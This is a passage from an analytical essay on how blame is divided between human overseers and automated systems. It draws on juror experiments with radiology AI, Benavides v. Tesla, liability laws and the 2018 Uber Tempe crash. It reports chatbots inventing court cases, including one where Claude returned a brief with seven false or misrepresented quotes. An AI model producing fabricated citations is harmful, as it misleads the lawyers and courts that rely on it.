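| US adults, 2023 | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.42 |
| German adults | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 | 0.30 |
| German adults | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 | 0.07 |
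| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 | 0.24 |
| German physicians | Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 | 0.76 |

Respondents judged a doctor more reasonable when the AI had supported the treatment, even though the treatment and the harm were the same. Among US adults this effect shrank by about two thirds between the two surveys, and the German increases of 0.07 and 0.24 could be due to chance. The protection therefore seems real but may be fading, at least in the US, and the 2020 result is a poor guide to how much an algorithm would protect a doctor from blame now.

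Radiologists face a similar choice when an AI also reads the scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, a radiologist had missed a chest abnormality in a patient who died after delayed treatment. Some participants heard nothing about AI, while others learned what an AI had concluded.

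*Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) reports that, in the brain case, 73% of participants sided against the radiologist when the AI had found the bleeding the radiologist missed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. Participants were more lenient when they learned how often the AI made mistakes.

Some extra blame is fair, because a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning has ignored evidence that a radiologist who got no warning never had. How much is fair depends on how often such warnings are wrong. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists had good reason to dismiss many of the AI's strongest warnings, but a jury sees only the dismissal that turned out to be a mistake.

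The same research team then varied how the radiologist worked in the same hypothetical case. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of mock jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, gives the counts as 106 of 142 and 74 of 140. The true difference is plausibly between 11 and 33 percentage points. The researchers haven't tested whether a second reading also helps when the AI misses the abnormality.

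A second look by the same person is far from an independent barrier, so it may do more to persuade a jury than to protect a patient. The incentive to agree with the AI is a bigger problem. In the brain case, half the jurors side against a radiologist who agrees with an AI that is wrong, and nearly three quarters side against one who overrules an AI that is right. A hospital that relies on its radiologists to overrule the AI is therefore asking them to take the greater legal risk.

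### How responsible the overseer feels

In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, the overseers themselves judged who was responsible. Each of the 274 participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble, and had up to seven seconds to choose an action in each. The AI left them one, two, four or all six of the possible actions, and in the first nine videos it never removed the correct one. In the last video every action led to a crash, so every participant experienced at least one. Participants then rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were.

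People with a single option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. The other three groups did not differ significantly, so even one alternative was enough to preserve the feeling of responsibility. The researchers report test statistics but no average ratings. By a standard formula, those statistics imply that the number of options explains about 36% of the variation in people's sense of responsibility, which is a large effect. The number of options had no significant effect on ratings of the developer's responsibility. For the system, the paper's abstract reports no change, but its results section reports a small effect, about 4% of the variation by the same formula.

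These are feelings of responsibility, and outsiders might judge the same overseers differently. An overseer with one button could reasonably feel that they did not cause the crash, but a newspaper reader learns only that a person was in charge and the drone crashed. Beckers and colleagues' participants recognised that a driver had little ability to act and blamed the driver anyway. Nobody has shown outsiders the drone overseer's screen and asked them how much blame is fair, which would test Elish's idea more directly.

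The single-option group also made the best decisions. The most restrictive design was therefore the best for a company that cares only about preventing crashes, but the person in the loop contributed almost nothing and was aware of this.

### How regular the pattern is

Experiments most consistently find that people hold a supervisor who had some way to intervene almost as responsible as if the supervisor had been doing the work, even when they recognise that the supervisor was poorly placed to act. This supports an important part of Elish's claim, because people make little allowance for limited control unless the supervisor clearly had none.

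The human is most likely to also take blame that belongs to the machine when nobody knows who erred, when the story leaves out the maker, or when the human overruled a system that turned out to be right. When the machine alone clearly made the mistake, people blame the machine, and a doctor who followed an AI's advice may be blamed less than one who had no such support. The 2.6-point gap in Awad and Levine's largest study is another reason not to treat the effect as a fixed feature of human judgement. Nearly all of these experiments asked people to react to a short invented story, without witnesses, lawyers or weeks of news coverage.

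Early accident reports are often written under conditions that favour a moral crumple zone. Reporters can identify the operator within hours, when the designer's decisions are still in company files and nobody has established what failed.

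## How the law divides responsibility between the reviewer and the maker

Courts have much more time than reporters to examine an accident, but many of the rules they apply also start with the person nearest the harm. Some newer laws move part of the responsibility to the company that made the system.

### The person who flies, drives, treats or signs

A US rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft and gives the pilot "final authority" over its operation, according to eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. In an emergency, the pilot may break other flight rules as far as necessary. But the rule gives the pilot no power over the aircraft's design, and it doesn't shield the manufacturer from liability. In 2021, for example, Boeing accepted liability to the families of those killed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302.

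Drivers have a similar duty but less help. Many cars can steer and keep their distance from the car ahead but need constant supervision, a level of automation the Society of Automotive Engineers calls Level 2. The person at the wheel is still legally the driver and must obey every traffic rule as if the system were off.

A doctor is liable for negligence if the treatment falls below what a reasonably competent doctor would have given, and an AI's advice does not replace that standard. In most American states, the maker of a prescription drug or device can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. If the doctor works for a hospital, the hospital usually has to pay for the doctor's negligence, but the doctor still faces professional discipline.

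Lawyers take responsibility for court filings by signing them. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief containing fictitious cases generated by ChatGPT. Florida has since changed its court rules so that filings must include a verification that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

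The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712 decisions at the end of 2025. By October 10, 2026, the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal software company. Not all of these are lawyers' mistakes, because many people represent themselves. American Legal Blogger counted 496 cases involving licensed attorneys among the 1,598 recorded by June 9, or 31%.

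Penalties for lawyers vary widely. ComplexDiscovery reports that an Oregon lawyer's misconduct led to $109,700 in sanctions and costs in early 2026, and that the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit imposed a $30,000 fine. In May, another lawyer paid $1,000 and had to take a three-hour course. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) recounts that after a clerk found fabricated quotes in this lawyer's first draft, the lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotes.

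Holding the lawyer responsible seems fair here. The lawyer controls what goes into the brief, knows or should know that chatbots invent cases, and can look up a decision in a few minutes. Reading the decision itself is also a more independent check than asking another AI tool, since a 2025 study cited by UNC Law Library found that specialist legal research tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time.

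Yet the number of recorded cases tripled in just over nine months while judges were punishing lawyers. More people were also using chatbots and more opponents were checking citations, so the rise does not prove that sanctions have no effect. But it is a reason not to assume that the threat of a penalty makes reviewers careful, even when checking is easy.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. This Level 2 system steered the car and controlled its speed, which it limited to 45 mph on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone, bent down to find it, and drove through a stop sign into a parked Chevrolet. The Chevrolet struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

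The facts in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) make it hard to call McGee, the driver, a moral crumple zone. He told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He could have braked, he understood that stopping at signs was his job, and the junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet away. The plaintiffs did not dispute that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash.

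Tesla had been better placed to intervene in the preceding months. In three months of ownership, McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car stopped him from using Autopilot after he ignored repeated warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched it on again. He had already received one strikeout on the final drive. Tesla's records showed this behaviour, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. Its manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads with an attentive driver, yet the software let him use it on a two-lane county road.

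After an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, in 2016, the NTSB had asked six carmakers to confine such systems to suitable conditions and to monitor drivers' attention better. Tesla did not respond. Before McGee's crash, the car's sensors detected the stop sign, the parked Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but the car neither sounded a warning nor braked. The parties disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the automatic braking.

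Tesla had argued in Autopilot crash cases that the driver was to blame. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*, the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash involved a driver who had been drinking, and the jury cleared the company. In *Benavides* the victims were bystanders, and the judge let a jury decide whether Autopilot's design and warnings were defective.

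In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, gives the compensation before any reduction for fault, which divides as follows:

| Compensation (millions of dollars) | Total | McGee's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benavides Leon's parents | 59 | 39.5 | 19.5 |
| Angulo | 70 | 46.9 | 23.1 |
| Both | 129 | 86.4 | 42.6 |

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total Tesla owes to about $243 million. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). McGee had settled separately. Florida law generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so the plaintiffs cannot collect McGee's $86.4 million from Tesla, even if he settled for less.

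In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the case as pending that summer, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

The appeal concerns both liability and the punitive damages. Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. The trial judge applied this to the full $129 million, which gives a cap of $387 million. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed by the business group and its allies, applies it to Tesla's share, which gives about $128 million and would cut the award by more than a third. The brief also asks the court to strike out the punitive damages altogether. In 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected a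 plaintiff's bid for punitive damages in *Banner*, a similar Autopilot case, because Tesla had complied with industry standards and given repeated warnings.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis and points out that the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible, at 67%. That figure doesn't settle whether the award was justified, because it measures McGee's contribution to the crash, whereas punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved. The *Banner* decision is the stronger objection, because federal courts applying Florida law normally follow Florida's appeals courts.

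### Laws that move responsibility away from the person

A legislature can divide responsibility before an accident happens instead of leaving it to a jury afterwards. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role of "user-in-charge" for cars that the government has authorised to drive themselves. The user-in-charge is a person in the car who could take control but is not controlling it while the self-driving feature is on. If the car runs a red light in that mode, the user-in-charge commits no offence. According to the law firm SHMA, the company that obtained the authorisation is responsible for how the car drives.

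The immunity does not cover the driver's condition or qualifications, so a drunk or unlicensed user-in-charge can still be prosecuted. It does not excuse careless driving after the person takes back control, and it ends if they do not respond to the car's request to take over within the time allowed. Under section 51 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, anyone who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge, which will probably require the car's data.

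McGee would have had no immunity, because Autopilot needed constant supervision. Nor would a safety driver watching an unauthorised test car, like the woman Arizona prosecutors charged after the Tempe crash. The Act therefore protects people whom the law no longer expects to supervise, but gives no immunity to those who must supervise a machine that rarely fails. It does make it an offence to market driver assistance misleadingly as self-driving. The immunity is not yet in force. The government has aimed to implement the Act in the second half of 2027, and in September 2026 Carrilho's *UK Automated Vehicles Act* still described full implementation as a future step.

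Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in defence that the AI did so autonomously. Other defences remain available, including evidence that someone else was at fault. The dose tool's maker could not tell a Californian court that the AI acted alone, but could still argue that the pharmacist should have caught the overdose. The hospital, as a user, could not blame the AI's autonomy either.

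The EU's new Product Liability Directive puts the most responsibility on the maker. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if nobody proves negligence. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. EU countries must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

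Under the directive, a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the victim because a third party's act or omission also contributed to the harm. If a European court found the same facts and damages as the Florida jury, Tesla would owe the full $129 million in compensation, and could then try to recover McGee's share from him. The preamble also states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. An instruction to check every output may therefore not protect a maker from liability if it could expect users to stop checking.

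The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or private data. It does not help an applicant who loses a loan or a benefit because a caseworker approved a wrong recommendation. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue providers and users of AI for negligence, so negligence claims still depend on national law.

### The argument over who should be liable

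The case for holding the reviewer liable rests on three premises:

- A person who may have to pay or face punishment checks more carefully.
- More careful checking stops more errors.
- Victims need someone to sue, and the reviewer is easy to identify.

The incentive failed with McGee, who looked away even though he was risking his life, a lawsuit and prosecution. Laboratory evidence also suggests that people's attention fades on a long watch even when they are motivated. Liability probably works better on deliberate decisions, such as whether to look up a citation or switch Autopilot back on after a strikeout.

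More checking also doesn't help a reviewer who has no independent information, such as the pharmacist whose screen showed the wrong weight. Liability may even give reviewers a reason to defer to the system, as the mock-juror experiments suggested for radiologists.

Victims need someone to sue, but few individual reviewers could pay $129 million. The employer, an insurer or the maker usually has more money. Victims can often sue the employer, so they can be compensated without anyone punishing the employee as a warning to others.

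The opposing argument starts from the principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply, an idea that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in 1970. Reviewers often cannot reduce it, because they don't control their workload, their screen or the system's design. The maker can change the system for every user at once, but has less reason to change it if the reviewer pays for the harm.

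Suppose a hospital's pharmacists approve 100,000 doses a year. Spending two more minutes on each dose would take about 3,300 hours, which at $60 an hour would cost that one hospital $200,000 a year. The maker could add a check that rejects implausible weights for, say, $50,000, and every hospital would benefit. A hospital with enough bargaining power might demand the check in its contract, but an individual pharmacist can't. If the law makes the pharmacist pay, the maker won't add the check, even though it is the cheapest fix.

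The argument is less decisive when both parties have an easy fix. McGee only had to look up, and Tesla could have locked him out of Autopilot for longer, which would also have affected thousands of other inattentive drivers. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, thought that the restrictions Tesla introduced in a later recall would "probably" have prevented the crash because McGee would have been suspended that day. But she conceded that his phone might have distracted him even without Autopilot. Dividing the fault gives both parties a reason to act, which is a good argument for the jury's approach, whatever the right percentages are.

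In its 2025 motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla argued that liability would lead makers to abandon safety features, and that any such feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others (Tesla, 2025). The Chamber added that the plaintiffs called for driver monitoring only in cars with a system like Autopilot, so Tesla could have reduced its exposure to liability by offering no driver assistance at all.

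This is a serious objection, because a maker pays for the people its product harms but is not paid by those it saves. Suppose a system prevents ten deaths a year and causes two, at $10 million each in damages. It saves eight lives on balance, but if customers will not pay an extra $20 million a year for it, the maker loses money and may withdraw it. Cessna did something similar in 1986, when it stopped making piston-engined aircraft, blaming the cost of lawsuits. It resumed only after Congress passed a law in 1994 barring most claims over light aircraft more than 18 years old.

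Product-liability law does not usually make a company pay for every death that involves its product. The victim has to show a defect, so the maker can reduce its legal risk by adding a reasonable safeguard. Tesla and the Chamber argue that the safeguards the plaintiffs wanted were not standard in 2019. This is a fair point about automatic braking for objects outside the lane, which might also have made cars brake unnecessarily. The argument is weaker for the other two safeguards, which were limiting the system to mapped highways and using a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a Cadillac with a hands-free system that did both.

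Large, unpredictable punitive damages probably discourage makers more than ordinary compensation does, since insurers can price a steady stream of claims. A legislature worried about makers withdrawing could therefore limit punitive damages and leave compensation alone. A Florida bill would have limited punitive damages and also restricted makers' liability more broadly, but it died in committee in March 2026, Electrek reports.

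Britain separates the victim's compensation from the dispute over fault. According to the law firm Shoosmiths, a 2018 Act makes insurers responsible for compensating victims of crashes involving automated vehicles. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. Victims therefore have much less reason to pursue the person at the wheel just because that person is the easiest to find. If the insurer pursues the manufacturer, the technical dispute is between two companies that can afford experts.

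## The Uber crash in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg died on March 18, 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit her in Tempe. No jury divided the fault for her death, as one did between the driver and the carmaker in *Benavides*, because Uber settled with her family and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty before a trial. The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's data, its cameras and interviews.

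Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a 2017 Volvo XC90 with an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that could do all the driving on routes the company had mapped. Uber required Vasquez to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. She had completed the same 11.2-mile loop in self-driving mode 73 times.

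At 9:58 p.m. the car was heading north on Mill Avenue at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Herzberg, aged 49, was walking a bicycle across the road from the median on the car's left. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away.

### The last six seconds

Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The system tracked her until the car struck her but never classified her as a pedestrian.

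| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still |
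| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds, gentle slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The software used an object's class and earlier positions to predict its path. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. But each time the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that the designers had not accounted for jaywalking.

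The positions the software discarded would have revealed the danger. Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median when radar first detected her. By 3.9 seconds before impact she was entering the left lane, which, judging by the lane widths, began about 20 feet from the median. She was crossing at nearly 6 feet per second. At that speed she would be near the middle of the car's lane about three and a half seconds later, just as the car arrived. The software instead kept predicting that she would stand still or travel up the road beside the car.

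The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 0.71 g, or for braking that built up faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second so that it could check whether the hazard was real or the driver could take over. Uber had added this pause, known as action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. The car did not alert the driver when the pause began. If the permitted braking still could not prevent a crash after that second, the car would only slow gradually and sound an alert. Vasquez got that alert 0.2 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

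The pause drew a lot of criticism, but it probably made only a modest difference that night. Because of the limit on how fast braking could build up, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, which was more time than it had left. A rough calculation suggests that if it had started braking at once within those limits, it would have hit Herzberg at 31 to 35 mph instead of 39. The larger failure was that for four seconds the software had the information to predict the collision and did not use it.

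### The barriers Uber removed

Holding back the brakes is easier to justify if another system can stop the car. The Volvo had a factory-installed system that warns the driver of a collision and then brakes automatically, including for pedestrians, but Uber's design switched it off whenever the ADS was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems within nine months of the crash.

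Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variants of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variants the car slowed enough for Herzberg to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the top speed at which the system was meant to handle pedestrians. But a physical test by Thatcham Research in the UK supports the simulation. Thatcham drove the same model of car at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

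Uber had also reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. When Vasquez joined in June 2017, one person sat ready to take over while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber combined the jobs in September and October 2017 because a new tablet had made note-taking simpler and the change let it run more cars. Vasquez, who had started training for the note-taking job, switched to working alone on October 25.

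Nobody measured how often the second person caught what the first one missed. In Skitka's simulations, two-person crews did no better than people working alone, so the second person might not have caught much. But a colleague sitting beside Vasquez would probably have noticed if she kept looking down, and could have told her to stop or reported her.

Without that colleague, Uber could still have checked on its drivers through a camera in each cabin. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the company's ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. It kept records only of the checks that found an infraction, so it could not work out what share of its drivers used phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed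 Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had earned a performance reward in the last quarter of 2017.

The self-driving group had over 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager solely responsible for safety. Its head of operations also managed safety, without experience in safety management. Each of the decisions above had a plausible reason, but nobody was responsible for assessing their combined effect.

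A hazard log would have made the problem easier to see, because its entry for "pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk" would have listed few controls besides the safety driver. Uber knew that pedestrians did this. It trained its drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies that crossed between crosswalks, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. Its cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times.

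An analyst using the LOPA conditions would have given Vasquez no credit, because they require an alarm and usually about 20 minutes to respond. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system disengaged itself with an alert, and she took control three seconds later. She may have been able to respond faster in an emergency, but the alert on Mill Avenue came a fifth of a second before impact.

Arizona relied on the driver too. In December 2016, after California had threatened legal action over Uber's testing there without a permit, Arizona's governor announced, "California may not want you, but we do." The quotation appears in *Defendant’s Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, filed by Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing. From March 1, 2018, a company testing cars with nobody inside had to send the state a written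 statement that the cars met some basic requirements. Uber did not have to, because its cars always had a person in them. The state therefore required less when a safety driver was present, without asking whether anyone could do the job Uber had designed.

### What the driver was doing

The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash. Vasquez spent 34% of that time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same section of Mill Avenue during the first lap of the loop. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The final look began about 6 seconds before the crash and ended about 1 second before it. *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu* (Sperling, 2018) describes a police report that says the look ended half a second before the crash. Her Hulu account was streaming a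 television show, *The Voice*, from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covered the whole drive.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The range depends on the starting point. At first detection the car was still in a curve, where drivers tend to watch their own lane. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg 243 feet ahead in plain view. A full stop from the car's speed takes 2.1 seconds, which leaves 3.5 seconds from first detection or about 1.9 from the start of the straight. The lower figure is rather strict, because a braking car covers less ground than one at full speed. The car needed only about 73 feet to stop, so a driver entering the straight could have waited roughly 2.6 seconds before braking.

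Darkness was a weak excuse for not seeing Herzberg. She appears in the dashcam footage only in the last two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited at the same hour found the road much better lit than it looks in the video. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards the site at 5 mph and saw a similarly dressed colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The officer knew what to look for, so the test shows that Herzberg was visible but not how soon an ordinary driver would have noticed her.

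Vasquez told federal investigators that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the tablet just before the crash. But according to the tablet's records, she had not touched it for about 19 minutes. Claims Journal (2018) reported that the Hulu records also undermined her statement that she had not been using her mobile devices.

Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), later argued in *Demand For Dismissal* that she was listening to the show but not watching it. They said it was playing through the car's speakers from her personal phone, which had a gold case and lay on the passenger seat, and that the phone by her right knee was her work phone, which had a black case. According to them, she was looking at Slack, a messaging program that Uber required her to monitor constantly.

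This account fits the streaming records, which show that a programme was playing but not that anyone was watching it. It conflicts with Vasquez's first statement, in which she said the work phone was on the seat. Uber also banned drivers from using phones, and the NTSB did not list monitoring Slack among their duties. Prosecutors called the lawyers' version an "alternative account of the events" that Vasquez could present at trial. The case never went to trial, so no court settled the question.

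She was looking away from the road in either version, so the difference matters more for judging Uber than for judging her. If the company required her to read messages while supervising the car, it created the distraction. Her lawyers also said that Uber encouraged drivers to listen to podcasts, audiobooks and shows to keep them from becoming complacent. If that is true, Uber knew that the job dulled drivers' attention and tried to counter this with entertainment.

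### From the first police statement to the plea

The first headlines were about a self-driving car that had killed someone. Elish describes how the coverage turned to Vasquez after television stations repeatedly played video of her glancing down and gasping. Within days, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that it appeared Uber "would likely not be at fault", and did not rule out charges against Vasquez. This was about two months before the NTSB published its preliminary findings on the software and the disabled brakes.

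Two of the three features that Elish associates with moral crumple zones were clearly present. The accident became public at once, and the car had behaved as designed, even when it withheld braking. The third feature, an operator who faces a failing system and seems able to save it, fits only in part. Vasquez seemed to have had a chance to prevent the crash, but the car did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact. Elish argued that, because people are known to be bad at taking over at the last moment, it was reasonable to question whether the safety driver's role was appropriate at all. Elish was writing before the final report and left open whether Vasquez had been looking at the tablet. Records later showed that Vasquez had not been, which makes her a less sympathetic example than she seemed in 2018.

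The criminal investigation soon narrowed to Vasquez. The Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, handled the case on behalf of Maricopa County, where Tempe is. In March 2019 she found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, Fortune (2019) reported, but asked the police to investigate Vasquez further and suggested an expert analysis of the crash video. The NTSB published its findings about Uber's organisation eight months later, but prosecutors still did not charge the company.

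In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty, according to KJZZ's *Negligent Homicide Charges Filed In Tempe Self-Driving Uber Death* (2020). A detective had testified that she looked down towards her right knee at least 166 times, sometimes smiling or laughing. Her lawyers asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury. Phoenix New Times reported that their motion argued jurors should have heard about the federal investigators' concerns over Uber, and about a whistleblower who had told police of unsafe practices at the company.

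Negligent homicide required a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The lawyers also argued that prosecutors had let the grand jury compare Vasquez with the driver of an ordinary car, when the right comparison was another person supervising a self-driving one.

On July 28, 2023, more than five years after the crash, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an undesignated felony, which the court could reclassify as a misdemeanour once she completed probation. The prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road (Newsday, 2023). Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash was bound to happen eventually.

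### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective supervision of its drivers and lack of adequate ways to counter their complacency, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also listed that Herzberg, whose blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, had crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transportation department had not overseen testing sufficiently.

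Reporters and lawyers could choose which part to quote. Connecticut Public (2020) quoted the probable cause in its story about the charge, while Vasquez's lawyers pointed out that her conduct did not appear until the ninth of the 19 findings. That order proves little because the findings aren't ranked. The second, for example, is that the emergency services responded well. Two findings are about what Vasquez did and eleven are about Uber.

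"Probable cause" also means something different in criminal law, where it is the standard for charging someone. The NTSB doesn't assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits over an accident. A newspaper reader who sees the driver described as the "probable cause" is unlikely to know this.

It is hard to see why Vasquez's inattention should be the cause and the other failures only contributing factors. Herzberg would likely have survived if Vasquez had been watching the road. Herzberg would also have survived in at least 17 of Volvo's 20 simulated variants of the crash if Uber had left the factory automatic braking on. So the ranking can't come from asking which change would have prevented the death. It may reflect a convention of starting with the person closest to the event, who is also the person a moral crumple zone forms around.

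Visual Expert, a human-factors website, makes the sharper criticism that the investigators contradicted their own analysis by blaming Vasquez. The analysis had emphasised how much worse people perform when they supervise a self-driving car than when they drive. The criticism is partly right. The NTSB wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation, and called her distraction a typical effect of complacency. But complacency is a better explanation for a driver's attention drifting than for her starting a television show before setting off. The estimate of 2 to 4 seconds is also for an attentive driver, and Uber was paying Vasquez to be attentive.

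In a statement attached to the report, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, attributed complacency to both Vasquez and Uber. He suggested that Vasquez looked at her phone because she had made the same trip 73 times without a problem, and that Uber dropped the second person because the testing was going so well.

### Was the blame misplaced?

The test for misplaced blame asks whether the person had limited control, had limited knowledge, or faced a task that people cannot do reliably.

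Vasquez had control of the car. She could brake or steer at any moment without asking anyone, and she could have chosen not to watch the show. She had no say over the disabling of the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, the lack of a second operator, or the system's one-second delay, during which it gave no warning. But a driver who was watching the road could probably have stopped the car anyway.

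Limited knowledge does not excuse her much either. She had trained for pedestrians who cross mid-block, and she knew that the system was still in development. She may not have known that the car would hold back its brakes without alerting her. That would matter if she had seen Herzberg and waited for the car to react, but she did not see Herzberg in time because she was looking away.

The last condition is harder to apply because the job had two parts. One was staying alert for 39 minutes while the car drove itself, and Mackworth's clock experiment suggested that people fail at this kind of task even when they try. The other was leaving a phone alone, which is much easier, and Uber had made that rule clear in training. Most of the blame for breaking it belongs to Vasquez.

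Still, 18 other operators had broken the same rule, and Uber found them with only occasional checks. Uber had recordings of its other drivers, so an investigator could have measured how much they looked down on the same loop at night. If they typically looked down 5% of the time, Vasquez's 34% would be far outside what the job produced, and a harsh judgement would be fair. If the typical figure were 25%, Uber would have been running a fleet of cars that nobody was properly watching, and her conduct would be better evidence about the job than about her. The NTSB published no such comparison. Her lawyers wanted the grand jury to see how she compared with other people doing the same work, and these figures would have shown that.

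Uber does worse on the test than Vasquez. It controlled every missing barrier. It knew that drivers used their phones, having dismissed nine for doing so, and that pedestrians crossed mid-block. It could also easily have checked on its drivers. Watching ten minutes of video for each of the 254 operators in Tempe would have taken about 42 hours each week, roughly one full-time job, and the Tempe centre already had 16 supervisors. If Vasquez's other shifts resembled the last one, a single ten-minute sample would probably have shown her looking at her phone.

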